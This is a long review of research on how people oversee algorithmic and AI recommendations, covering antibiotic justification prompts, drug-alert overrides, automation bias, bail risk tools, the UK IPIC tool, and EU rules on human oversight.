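Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any group. People who saw scores for the reasoning steps opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. They seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence.

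The two experiments probably differ mainly in what the highlights measured. GPT-5 compared each sentence with the source documents, so a highlight was usually a good reason to check. The shading reflected how likely the AI was to choose a particular word, and a likely word can still be wrong. The medical answers were also harder to check than sentences based on a company document that participants could open with one click.

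Highlights can also make the rest of a text seem reliable. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, cautions that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. The danger is greatest with methods that measure uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times, because a model that repeats a false claim each time will appear certain. Kamei and colleagues could not test how people respond to an unmarked error, because their software had flagged every planted error.

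### Critiques shown beside the AI's suggestions

A written critique can raise problems that highlighting cannot, such as a missing topic or a one-sided selection of evidence. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI that suggested factors for judging the candidates. The system could also show "provocations", AI-written criticisms of its suggestions and alternatives to them. The researchers report that these led people to think critically and reflect on their own reasoning, but their evidence is qualitative, and they leave measuring the effect to future work.

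von Davier and Forlizzi (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, came to a similarly favourable view after building two prototypes, one for interpreting art and one for assessing privacy risks. They argue that provocations should suit the field and adapt to the user's expertise. Their evidence comes from their own observations and from users' feedback. Participants' impressions were a poor guide to performance in the experiments on plans and highlights, so critiques still need a test that counts how many planted errors people catch with and without them, and how many sound suggestions they reject.

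## Written justifications for antibiotic prescriptions

One of the best tests of written justifications was a trial without AI in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Software asked clinicians to explain in writing why they were prescribing an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics rarely help. A fixed rule based on the diagnosis and the drug triggered the request. The trial matters for AI review because it followed 248 clinicians for 18 months as they treated their own patients, whereas most experiments on AI advice last a single session.

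In 2016, Daniella Meeker, Jason Doctor and colleagues published the results of a trial covering antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections, acute bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause most of these illnesses, so an antibiotic usually exposes the patient to side effects for no benefit and helps bacteria become resistant. Earlier attempts to educate or reward clinicians had generally cut prescribing by only about 10%. The researchers suspected that many clinicians already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics anyway, often because patients wanted them.

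### What the software asked for

According to the trial's published plan, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the alert appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered one of the listed diagnoses. It showed a summary of the guideline, followed by an instruction for anyone who still wanted to prescribe: "please check the box and write your reason for doing so". It had no menu of ready-made reasons.

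The alert also warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the software entered the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, they did not have to write anything and the software did not add the sentence. To avoid pointless alerts, the software did not show one when the patient's record listed a chronic condition that might mean the guideline did not apply.

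The researchers called this accountable justification. Clinicians could still prescribe without giving a reason, but their colleagues could then see that they had given none.

The trial also tested two other interventions. "Suggested alternatives" showed clinicians a list of other treatments and leaflets to give the patient, but they were not asked for a reason. "Peer comparison" was a regular email with the clinician's own rate of inappropriate prescribing. The 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates read in the subject line that they were top performers, and everyone else read that they were not and were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics.

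The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions, so they could estimate the effect of each while accounting for the others. They found no significant evidence that the interventions strengthened or weakened one another. Every clinician, including those in the control practices, took a short course on the guidelines.

### Fewer prescriptions, including in the control practices

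The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic.

| | At the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that of control practices, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

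By the end of the trial, the written justification was preventing about seven inappropriate prescriptions per 100 visits. Its estimated effect was the largest of the three interventions, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it worked better than the emails or even the list of alternatives.

In a policy brief, the USC Schaeffer Center (2016) attributes the whole fall from 23.2% to 5.2%, a 77% reduction, to the prompt. But the control practices, which had no prompt, also cut their prescribing by 11 points. If the justification practices had done the same without the prompt, their rate would have been about 12%. The prompt would then account for the drop from about 12% to about 5%, a reduction of a little over half.

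A smaller pilot shows how much prescribing can fall for other reasons. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tried the same three interventions on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, and the justification prompt made no measurable difference (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). Even among the four clinicians with no intervention, it fell from 12.3% to 3.4%.

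The pilot's researchers suspected that clinicians had changed their behaviour because they knew they were in a study, or because colleagues in the same clinic influenced one another. The main trial reduced influence between colleagues by randomising practices in separate buildings. The pilot is too small to contradict the main result, since the whole clinic wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions that year and the interval includes a halving of the odds. Still, it suggests that asking for reasons may add little where people already feel watched.

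The trial measured whether clinicians followed the guideline. That is a reasonable standard of accuracy for colds and bronchitis in patients without complicating conditions, so fewer prescriptions probably meant better decisions. Clinicians could also have improved their figures by recording a different diagnosis, such as pneumonia, but the pilot's researchers looked for a shift in the mix of diagnoses and found no sign of one.

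### After the prompts stopped

The researchers then ended all the interventions and followed the practices for another 12 months. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives the results.

| | When the interventions stopped | 12 months later | Change relative to control, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | n/a |
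| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | +3.8 (−10.3 to 17.9) |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | +6.5 (4.2 to 8.8) |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |

The prescribing rate in the justification practices had been 8.1 percentage points lower than in the control practices. A year later the gap was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. Practices that had received the emails still prescribed significantly less than the control practices.

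CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* quotes the researchers' explanation that clinicians may have quickly noticed that the prompts had disappeared, whereas the emails might have led them to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor. The effect of peer feedback does wear off, though. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses Following the Conclusion of an Education and Feedback Intervention in Primary Care*, a study of 29 practices, prescribing for respiratory illnesses fell from 35.2% to 23.0% while clinicians received feedback, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after it ended.

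The prompt was still reducing prescriptions after 18 months, so clinicians had not simply started filling it in without thinking. That is encouraging for anyone designing a review step. But most clinicians apparently had not formed a habit that would last without the prompt. Doctor recommends leaving such prompts in place permanently because they cost little.

### "Anxiety" and "benefits outweigh risk"

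If the prompt worked by making clinicians think through their reasons, one might expect them to write good ones. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examined 560 justifications by 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago. The justifications came from later pilots of the same kind of alert, for opioids, risky drug combinations in older people and unnecessary tests, so they can only suggest what clinicians in the antibiotic trial wrote.

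The average justification was 29 characters long, slightly longer than one clinician's entry, "acute pain, short course". Many were only a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety". Other clinicians wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks without naming either, and one just wrote "discussed". A few justifications were much better. One clinician who ordered a prostate cancer test for an older man explained that the patient had bone pain and had refused investigation of an earlier raised result.

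Three physicians rated each justification for clinical appropriateness on a nine-point scale, without seeing the rest of the patient's record. They placed 65% in the middle of the scale, as uncertain, and had to discuss 70% to agree on a category. A colleague who read only the justification therefore usually couldn't tell whether the decision was sound, though this doesn't show that the decisions were poor.

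Some entries were useful to the people who maintained the alerts. For example, an entry could show that the alert about urine tests had appeared only because the clinician hadn't recorded the patient's urinary symptoms in the right place. Like the comments on faulty alerts that Aaron and colleagues read, such entries can help improve the software even when they do little to explain the decision.

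### How poor reasons can accompany better decisions

Part of the answer is that clinicians who drop the antibiotic write nothing, since only those who go ahead have to give a reason. On the estimate above, about 12 of every 100 visits would have ended in an inappropriate prescription without the prompt, compared with five with it. Only those five produced justifications, and they probably included both clinicians with a special reason and clinicians who paid little attention to the alert. An organisation that judged the prompt by the quality of the justifications would be looking only at cases where it had failed to change the decision.

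That does not explain why clinicians dropped the other seven. In their plan, Persell and colleagues expected the alert to reduce prescribing because it tells clinicians what the profession recommends, exposes their choice to colleagues, and makes not prescribing the easier option. The trial was not designed to separate these effects.

Extra effort is probably the weakest explanation. Typing four words takes a few seconds, and persuading a disappointed patient to go home without antibiotics may well take longer. Even a small interruption can irritate busy clinicians enough that they try to avoid it, but if typing were the main deterrent, they could have prescribed the antibiotics and left the box blank.

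There is more support for the idea that clinicians prescribed less because they were concerned about others reading their justifications. The emails took no effort and did not interrupt anyone, yet they reduced prescribing by almost as much as the justifications did, so clinicians evidently care how their prescribing compares with that of others. However, in about a third of encounters in the later pilots, clinicians let the software record that they had given no justification, so the prospect of a colleague reading this did not embarrass everyone.

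If writing reasons had changed clinicians' views about when antibiotics help, the change in prescribing should have outlasted the prompts, but most of it did not. Clinicians may have reconsidered each patient's case only when the alert appeared. Or the alert may simply have reminded them of the guideline at the right moment, with the writing adding little. The suggested alternatives also interrupted clinicians, without asking them to write, and their estimated effect was only two points smaller, though it was not statistically significant.

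The most plausible explanation for the effect seems to be a combination of the alert's reminder and clinicians' concern for their reputation. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians the same alert and randomly assigning them a text box that colleagues can read, a text box that nobody will read, or a button to continue. If the private text box worked as well as the public one, there would be a much stronger case that reflection contributes to the effect.

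### Override reasons for drug alerts

Hospitals have also asked clinicians for reasons when they override drug-safety alerts, which warn about allergies, interactions and doses. These requests are made on a far larger scale but have a much worse record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Their most common reasons included "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

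*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Expert reviewers judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate, in many cases because the combination could cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure or a toxic excess of serotonin. For 44% of the overrides, the clinician chose "will monitor as recommended" from a menu. Because that entry takes one click and describes a future action, a later reader can't tell whether the clinician had carefully planned the monitoring or quickly dismissed the alert. Clinicians selected "other" 98 times, but explained what they meant in only 18 cases.

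At the Riyadh hospitals, where 68% of the typed reasons were nonsense, the menu made it easy to answer without giving a reason. Alsaidan and colleagues found that the most common entry, at 43%, was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert. Alerts were also frequent, at 323 for every 100 drugs that staff ordered for inpatients. Four-fifths of all alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and some appeared only because a physician had combined tablets of different strengths to make up a single dose.

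The antibiotic prompt appeared rarely by comparison. The 248 clinicians had 16,959 relevant visits in 18 months, or about four per clinician per month. At the prescribing rates from the start of the trial, each clinician would have set off the alert roughly once a month. The true number was somewhat higher because the alert also covered sinus infections and sore throats, but it was still low enough for a clinician to read every alert.

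Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because there are too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Ray and Wilson (2026) note that the criteria for identifying it are poorly defined, so there is no accepted number of alerts per day beyond which people stop reading them.

Requiring reasons can also cause errors. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, staff at an English hospital described a blood clot alert that appeared with every drug until the prescriber either completed an assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. One prescriber, who was entering many drugs, had got used to "clicking without sometimes looking" and forgot to press the override button for one of them. A colleague later asked why the patient's potassium had not been prescribed.

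Physicians can override alerts frequently even when they are paying attention to them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, physicians overrode more than half of the alerts recommending blood-pressure treatment. The usual reasons were that they would first repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient. The researchers took this as evidence that the physicians had read the advice and had sensible reasons to wait.

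The antibiotic prompt differed from most of these alerts in other ways too. Clinicians had to write their own reason, and colleagues could see it. Prescribing no antibiotic was also an acceptable way to treat a cold, whereas a physician who cancels a heart drug because of an interaction has to find another treatment. No study varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

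### When discouraging overrides does harm

Requiring people to justify overrides can improve their decisions only if enough of the overrides it prevents would have been mistakes. In the antibiotic trial, nearly all of them would have been mistakes, at least by the guideline's standard, because the software had already excluded most patients with good reasons for an exception.

By contrast, pharmacists judged 79% of the sampled overrides of drug alerts in Riyadh appropriate. If requiring better reasons had prevented 100 of these overrides at random, it would have stopped about 21 bad decisions and 79 good ones. That would have been worthwhile only if a bad override did almost four times as much harm as preventing a good one. However, the pharmacists judged only 43% of overrides of one type of allergy alert appropriate, so preventing those at random would have stopped more bad decisions than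 good ones.

The same calculation applies when software asks a reviewer to justify rejecting an AI's answer. If most rejections are correct, discouraging them increases overreliance. Before making disagreement harder, an organisation therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are right when they disagree with the AI. The researchers in the antibiotic trial could use an established guideline to judge prescriptions, but an AI's answer to a new case does not have the same authority.

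### Alerts that block the order

Software can also block an order instead of asking for a reason, which designers call a hard stop. A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop, meant to prevent physicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Physicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% of ordinary ones.

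But four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, and the hospital's review board ended the trial after six months. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The strong alert appeared 194 times, so it stopped about 85 more orders than the ordinary alert would have, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment.

According to TechTarget, a systematic review concluded that hard stops have an important role but that researchers still need to work out how best to use them. The reviewers urged hospitals to involve users in designing hard stops and to watch for harm. Physicians in one study accepted hard stops well, probably because they saw few of them.

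Reviews of alerts in general reach mixed conclusions. AHRQ PSNet summarises one in which 17 of 23 studies of interruptive prescribing alerts in hospitals found a significant benefit. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care in primary care* reports favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts against unnecessary care. Neither figure shows whether asking for a reason helps. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that studies often describe their alerts in too little detail to compare features.

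An alert may also work by giving physicians new information. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reports a trial of prompts in 59 hospitals. The prompts estimated each pneumonia patient's risk of infection with drug-resistant bacteria and recommended a standard antibiotic if the risk was low. Use of broader antibiotics fell by 28.4%, with no increase in transfers to intensive care or length of stay. An estimate of a patient's own risk gives clinicians a new reason to change the order, unlike a general reminder about colds, which repeats what they have already learned.

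### When having to justify oneself improves thinking

Psychologists were studying accountability, the expectation that one will have to explain oneself to others, long before hospitals used such prompts. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached their decision than in the outcome.

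People tend to adopt their audience's view when they know what it wants to hear, and to look for arguments in their own defence when they have already committed themselves.

The antibiotic prompt met few of the conditions for careful thought, because it stated the approved answer and appeared after the clinician had placed the order. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, some clinicians would give in to the guideline and the rest would defend their choice with whatever came to mind. That fits both the fall in prescribing and the stock phrases in the later pilots. But this description is incomplete, because clinicians who had seen the alert before knew they would have to justify an antibiotic, and some may have changed their minds before ordering anything.

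Giving in to the guideline was fine here because it was nearly always right. The same pressure would lead people to accept an AI's mistakes.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

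In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers made students answerable for different parts of the task. Those answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed less of what the aid had overlooked and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Students answerable for speed, or for a separate task of keeping a target centred, did not show this improvement.

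The students were accountable for making the right decision, whether or not it agreed with the machine. With most override prompts, people have to explain themselves only when they reject the recommendation. A closer equivalent to the students' accountability would be to tell AI reviewers beforehand that they may be asked to explain any of their decisions, including acceptances. Asking about a random sample would keep these requests rare enough for people to take them seriously.

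Students in a laboratory may respond to being held accountable more than professionals do. In a 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

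## Giving reasons for departing from an algorithm: bail courts, immigration offices and the law

Software that asks for a reason only when someone rejects its recommendation makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to write a reason. Rejecting ten of them adds half an hour of writing, while a colleague who accepts all 40 can use that time for other cases. This matters even if the official is diligent and distrusts the software, as long as some cases are close and managers count how many get finished.

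The antibiotic prompt was one-sided in the same way, but it steered clinicians towards a guideline that was nearly always right for the patients it covered. Governments have attached similar rules to recommendations about migrants and defendants, but those recommendations have much less authority.

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, recommends next steps for officials to consider in a migrant's case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the ministry's internal documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. Officials must explain why they reject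 a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The second difference may matter as much as the first. An official who hastily accepts a bad recommendation has less time to correct the mistake than one who hastily rejects a good one. The design therefore encourages officials to accept bad recommendations and also makes that mistake harder to undo.

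Privacy International fears that officials with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp the recommendations. That is plausible, but the group gives no figures on how often officials accept them, and a high acceptance rate could also mean that the recommendations are good. The ministry could test this by having other officials decide a sample of the accepted cases without seeing the recommendations.

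It is also unclear whether IPIC is AI in the usual sense. The ministry told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that a "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions to produce a recommendation, which sounds like a set of fixed filters. This makes little difference to the official, who still has to take the time to notice wrong recommendations. Fixed filters can produce these when the records are wrong, and Privacy International says that immigration records have contained wrong names, photographs or immigration statuses in thousands of cases.

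### How a recommendation becomes a reference point

Disagreeing with an algorithm can expose people to blame as well as the work of writing reasons. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant commits a crime, the judge will probably face harder questions than one who followed advice to release. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this penalty for disagreeing.

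The judge in the model can make two mistakes. One is jailing a person who would have caused no trouble, at a cost of *w*. The other is releasing a person who then commits a crime or misses court, at a cost of *r*. A judge who cares only about these costs should release anyone whose chance of misconduct is no higher than

*w* ÷ (*w* + *r*)

A recommendation gives the judge information, so a sensible judge will revise their estimate of that chance. McLaughlin and Spiess add a second effect, in which the recommended action becomes a reference point and a mistake made against it hurts more than the same mistake made in line with it. If wrongly releasing someone against a recommendation to detain costs the judge an extra *b*, the threshold falls to

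*w* ÷ (*w* + *r* + *b*)

If wrongly detaining someone against a recommendation to release costs an extra *a*, the threshold rises to

(*w* + *a*) ÷ (*w* + *r* + *a*)

They justify the assumption in two ways. First, departing from a recommendation may trigger an audit or public criticism. Second, prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, holds that people feel a loss relative to a reference point more strongly than an equal gain.

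A duty to give reasons is slightly different because it burdens the judge at every disagreement with the algorithm, including those that turn out well. The model can include this burden as a fixed amount *k* per disagreement. The table uses the invented values *w* = 1, *r* = 3, *b* = 2, *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.2.

| | Highest chance of misconduct at which the judge releases |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 25% |
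| Detention recommended, extra blame for a mistake | 17% |
| Release recommended, extra blame for a mistake | 40% |
| Detention recommended, reason needed to disagree | 20% |
| Release recommended, reason needed to disagree | 30% |
| Either recommended, reason needed for every decision | 25% |

Suppose a judge considers everything, including the software's recommendation, and estimates that a defendant has a 22% chance of misconduct. The judge would release the defendant if disagreeing with the software required no explanation. But if the software recommends detention and the judge must explain any disagreement, the judge detains the defendant, even though the estimated risk is the same.

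A possible remedy, based on the last row, is to require a reason for every decision. Following the algorithm would then take as much extra work as departing from it, so the requirement would no longer favour following it, though decision-makers would still fear blame. Asking for reasons for a random sample of decisions, as suggested earlier for AI reviewers, would have the same effect with less writing.

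In the model, the harm comes from lost information. The algorithm was trained on thousands of past cases, but only the judge has heard the defendant answer questions. A judge who simply follows the algorithm makes no use of what they heard. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that software should recommend detention less often if judges are afraid to contradict it, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. They also consider hiding the risk score in borderline cases, since judges tend to read a high score as a recommendation. Hiding the score discards some information, but they show that it can still improve decisions. They derived these results from a model and did not test them on real judges.

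### Bail judges in New Jersey and Kentucky

Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), a court that departs from a risk assessment's recommendation on how to release a defendant must explain why in the release document. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge had declined to follow a recommendation to detain and had not written down why, so the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for the judge to supply the reasons. Reasons written after the decision could help a higher court review it, but they came too late to improve it.

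Judges who follow a recommendation to detain must also explain their decision, because another provision, the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons for every detention order. Only a judge who releases someone on the recommended terms can skip the explanation. This gives judges a small incentive to release defendants, which fits the law's presumption that most should go free before trial.

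Other rules worked in the opposite direction. A 2018 opinion published by New Jersey Courts says that recommendations do not replace the judge's discretion, but it also quotes a court rule under which a recommendation against release could be enough evidence on its own to detain someone. A judge who agreed with such a recommendation therefore already had a reason to write down.

Kentucky provides better evidence on how judges respond. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Court officers phoned judges soon after each arrest and could tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk. The checklist had 12 questions (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction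 added one. A total of up to 13 counted as low or moderate risk, and 14 to 24 as high.

In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Judges could still require it if they gave a reason, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

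Because the checklist stayed the same, Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Releases without money bail rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk cases, and by around 40% among defendants just below the cut-off.

Part of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made officers report them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself still raised releases without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright also found that release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label gave judges no new information about them.

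Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge who released a defendant could say that the legislature had recommended it.

Anyone who departs from a score lacks this protection. Albright cites a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail killed someone. The district attorney then faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. The paper also quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a student go home once software had labelled the student high risk. In these examples the risk is to a person's reputation or career, but fear of being sued gives professionals the same incentive to follow the software.

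The Kentucky data fit this account well, but they do not rule out that the effort of explaining contributed to the effect, because the same law introduced both the recommendation and the duty to explain. That effort probably did not contribute much, since two words were enough for an explanation.

The duty to give reasons also didn't make judges follow the algorithm consistently. Before the law, they released only 32% of defendants without money bail, although 90% had low or moderate scores. A 50% increase would raise that share to about half. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges gradually returned to their previous bail practices. Pretrial releases rose only slightly,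 while missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial also increased. Whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs time in jail against those harms.

Albright points out that the cut-off was a political choice. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have recommended release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The same checklist could have pushed judges either way. Albright also cites a study of the US immigration enforcement agency, where the release rate halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

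### When most overrides are mistakes

As with drug alerts, discouraging disagreement makes sense only if most of it is mistaken, and for many judges it seems to be. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. They developed statistical methods to account for not knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

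Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events. According to Albright, they also found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

A court that discourages all its judges equally from overriding an algorithm can lose good decisions by its better judges. Suppose ten judges each override the algorithm 100 times. Nine are right in 45 of their overrides, and the tenth is right in 70. That makes 475 good overrides and 525 bad ones, so preventing them all would give a net gain of 50 correct decisions. Preventing only the nine weaker judges' overrides would give a net gain of 90, because the tenth judge makes 40 more good overrides than bad ones.

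Requiring judges to give reasons might do some of this sorting by itself. A judge who knows that the defendant has just entered a treatment programme has something specific to write, whereas one who is nervous about last week's headlines does not. This works only if someone reads the reasons and rejects those that just say "flight risk". The requirement could also have the opposite effect if careful judges find a short explanation inadequate and give up on departing from the algorithm, while careless ones type a stock phrase. None of the bail studies tested which of these happens.

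The 90% figure also comes from only one group of judges and one algorithm. In the Dane County bail trial, the formula alone would probably have done worse than the judge.

Judges also care about more than predicting crime accurately. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges used the scores less over time, and there was no robust fall in reoffending. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the largest change was that defendants under 23 went to prison more often relative to older ones.

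Young people reoffend more often, so their youth raises their risk score, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the score for that reason may predict reoffending poorly and still be making a deliberate decision about punishment. Written reasons would at least let a later reader distinguish such a decision from an error, which is not possible from a count of overrides alone.

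### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and the strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful".

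Green makes two objections. The first is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The second is that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. The agency and the vendor can also blame the official, who had the last word.

Requiring reasons only when officials depart from a recommendation makes this second problem worse. When an official accepts a bad recommendation, the file contains no explanation, and the official appears to have agreed freely. An investigator reading the file later could not see that disagreeing would have taken longer.

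Green wants to move the main check from the individual decision to the adoption of the tool. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all. If it relied on human oversight, it would also need evidence that this kind of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

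Human oversight sometimes works. Yan's trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they answered before seeing it, and a tenth of the bail judges improved on their algorithm. These results count against treating all human oversight as a sham, but they narrow Green's argument more than they refute it, since an agency with such evidence could present it under Green's proposal.

Another reply is that people value human decisions for reasons other than accuracy. Someone facing deportation may want an official who can hear facts that aren't in any database and who must answer for the result. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgement about individual circumstances. But an official who hardly ever departs from the recommendation does not provide that, even under a policy meant to ensure it.

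The proposal may be most vulnerable in practice. An agency that wants a tool will write a favourable justification, and few members of the public have the time or expertise to challenge it. Reviewers at this level can rubber-stamp too. The approval stage helps, because an agency can less easily ignore a body that can refuse than a reader who can only complain, but much depends on who sits on that body and how often they refuse. Delay also does harm when officials are making poor decisions without the tool, as most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did when they overrode theirs.

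### European and British law

The EU's AI Act, which Green discusses as a proposal, is now law. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, immigration and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

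The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a watch list. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify both people. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

For everything else, Article 14 requires neither a written reason nor proof that overseers catch errors. An organisation could probably show compliance with design documents, training records and logs, even if these only showed that a person was able to review the output, not that they did. The Article also requires that overseers can reject an output, but does not protect them from blame if they reject one wrongly.

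Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Under that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision, but under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all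 the relevant data, and the organisation should record the reviewer's role. If staff routinely apply the automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

Courts have enforced this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in removing drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A refusal can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs it.

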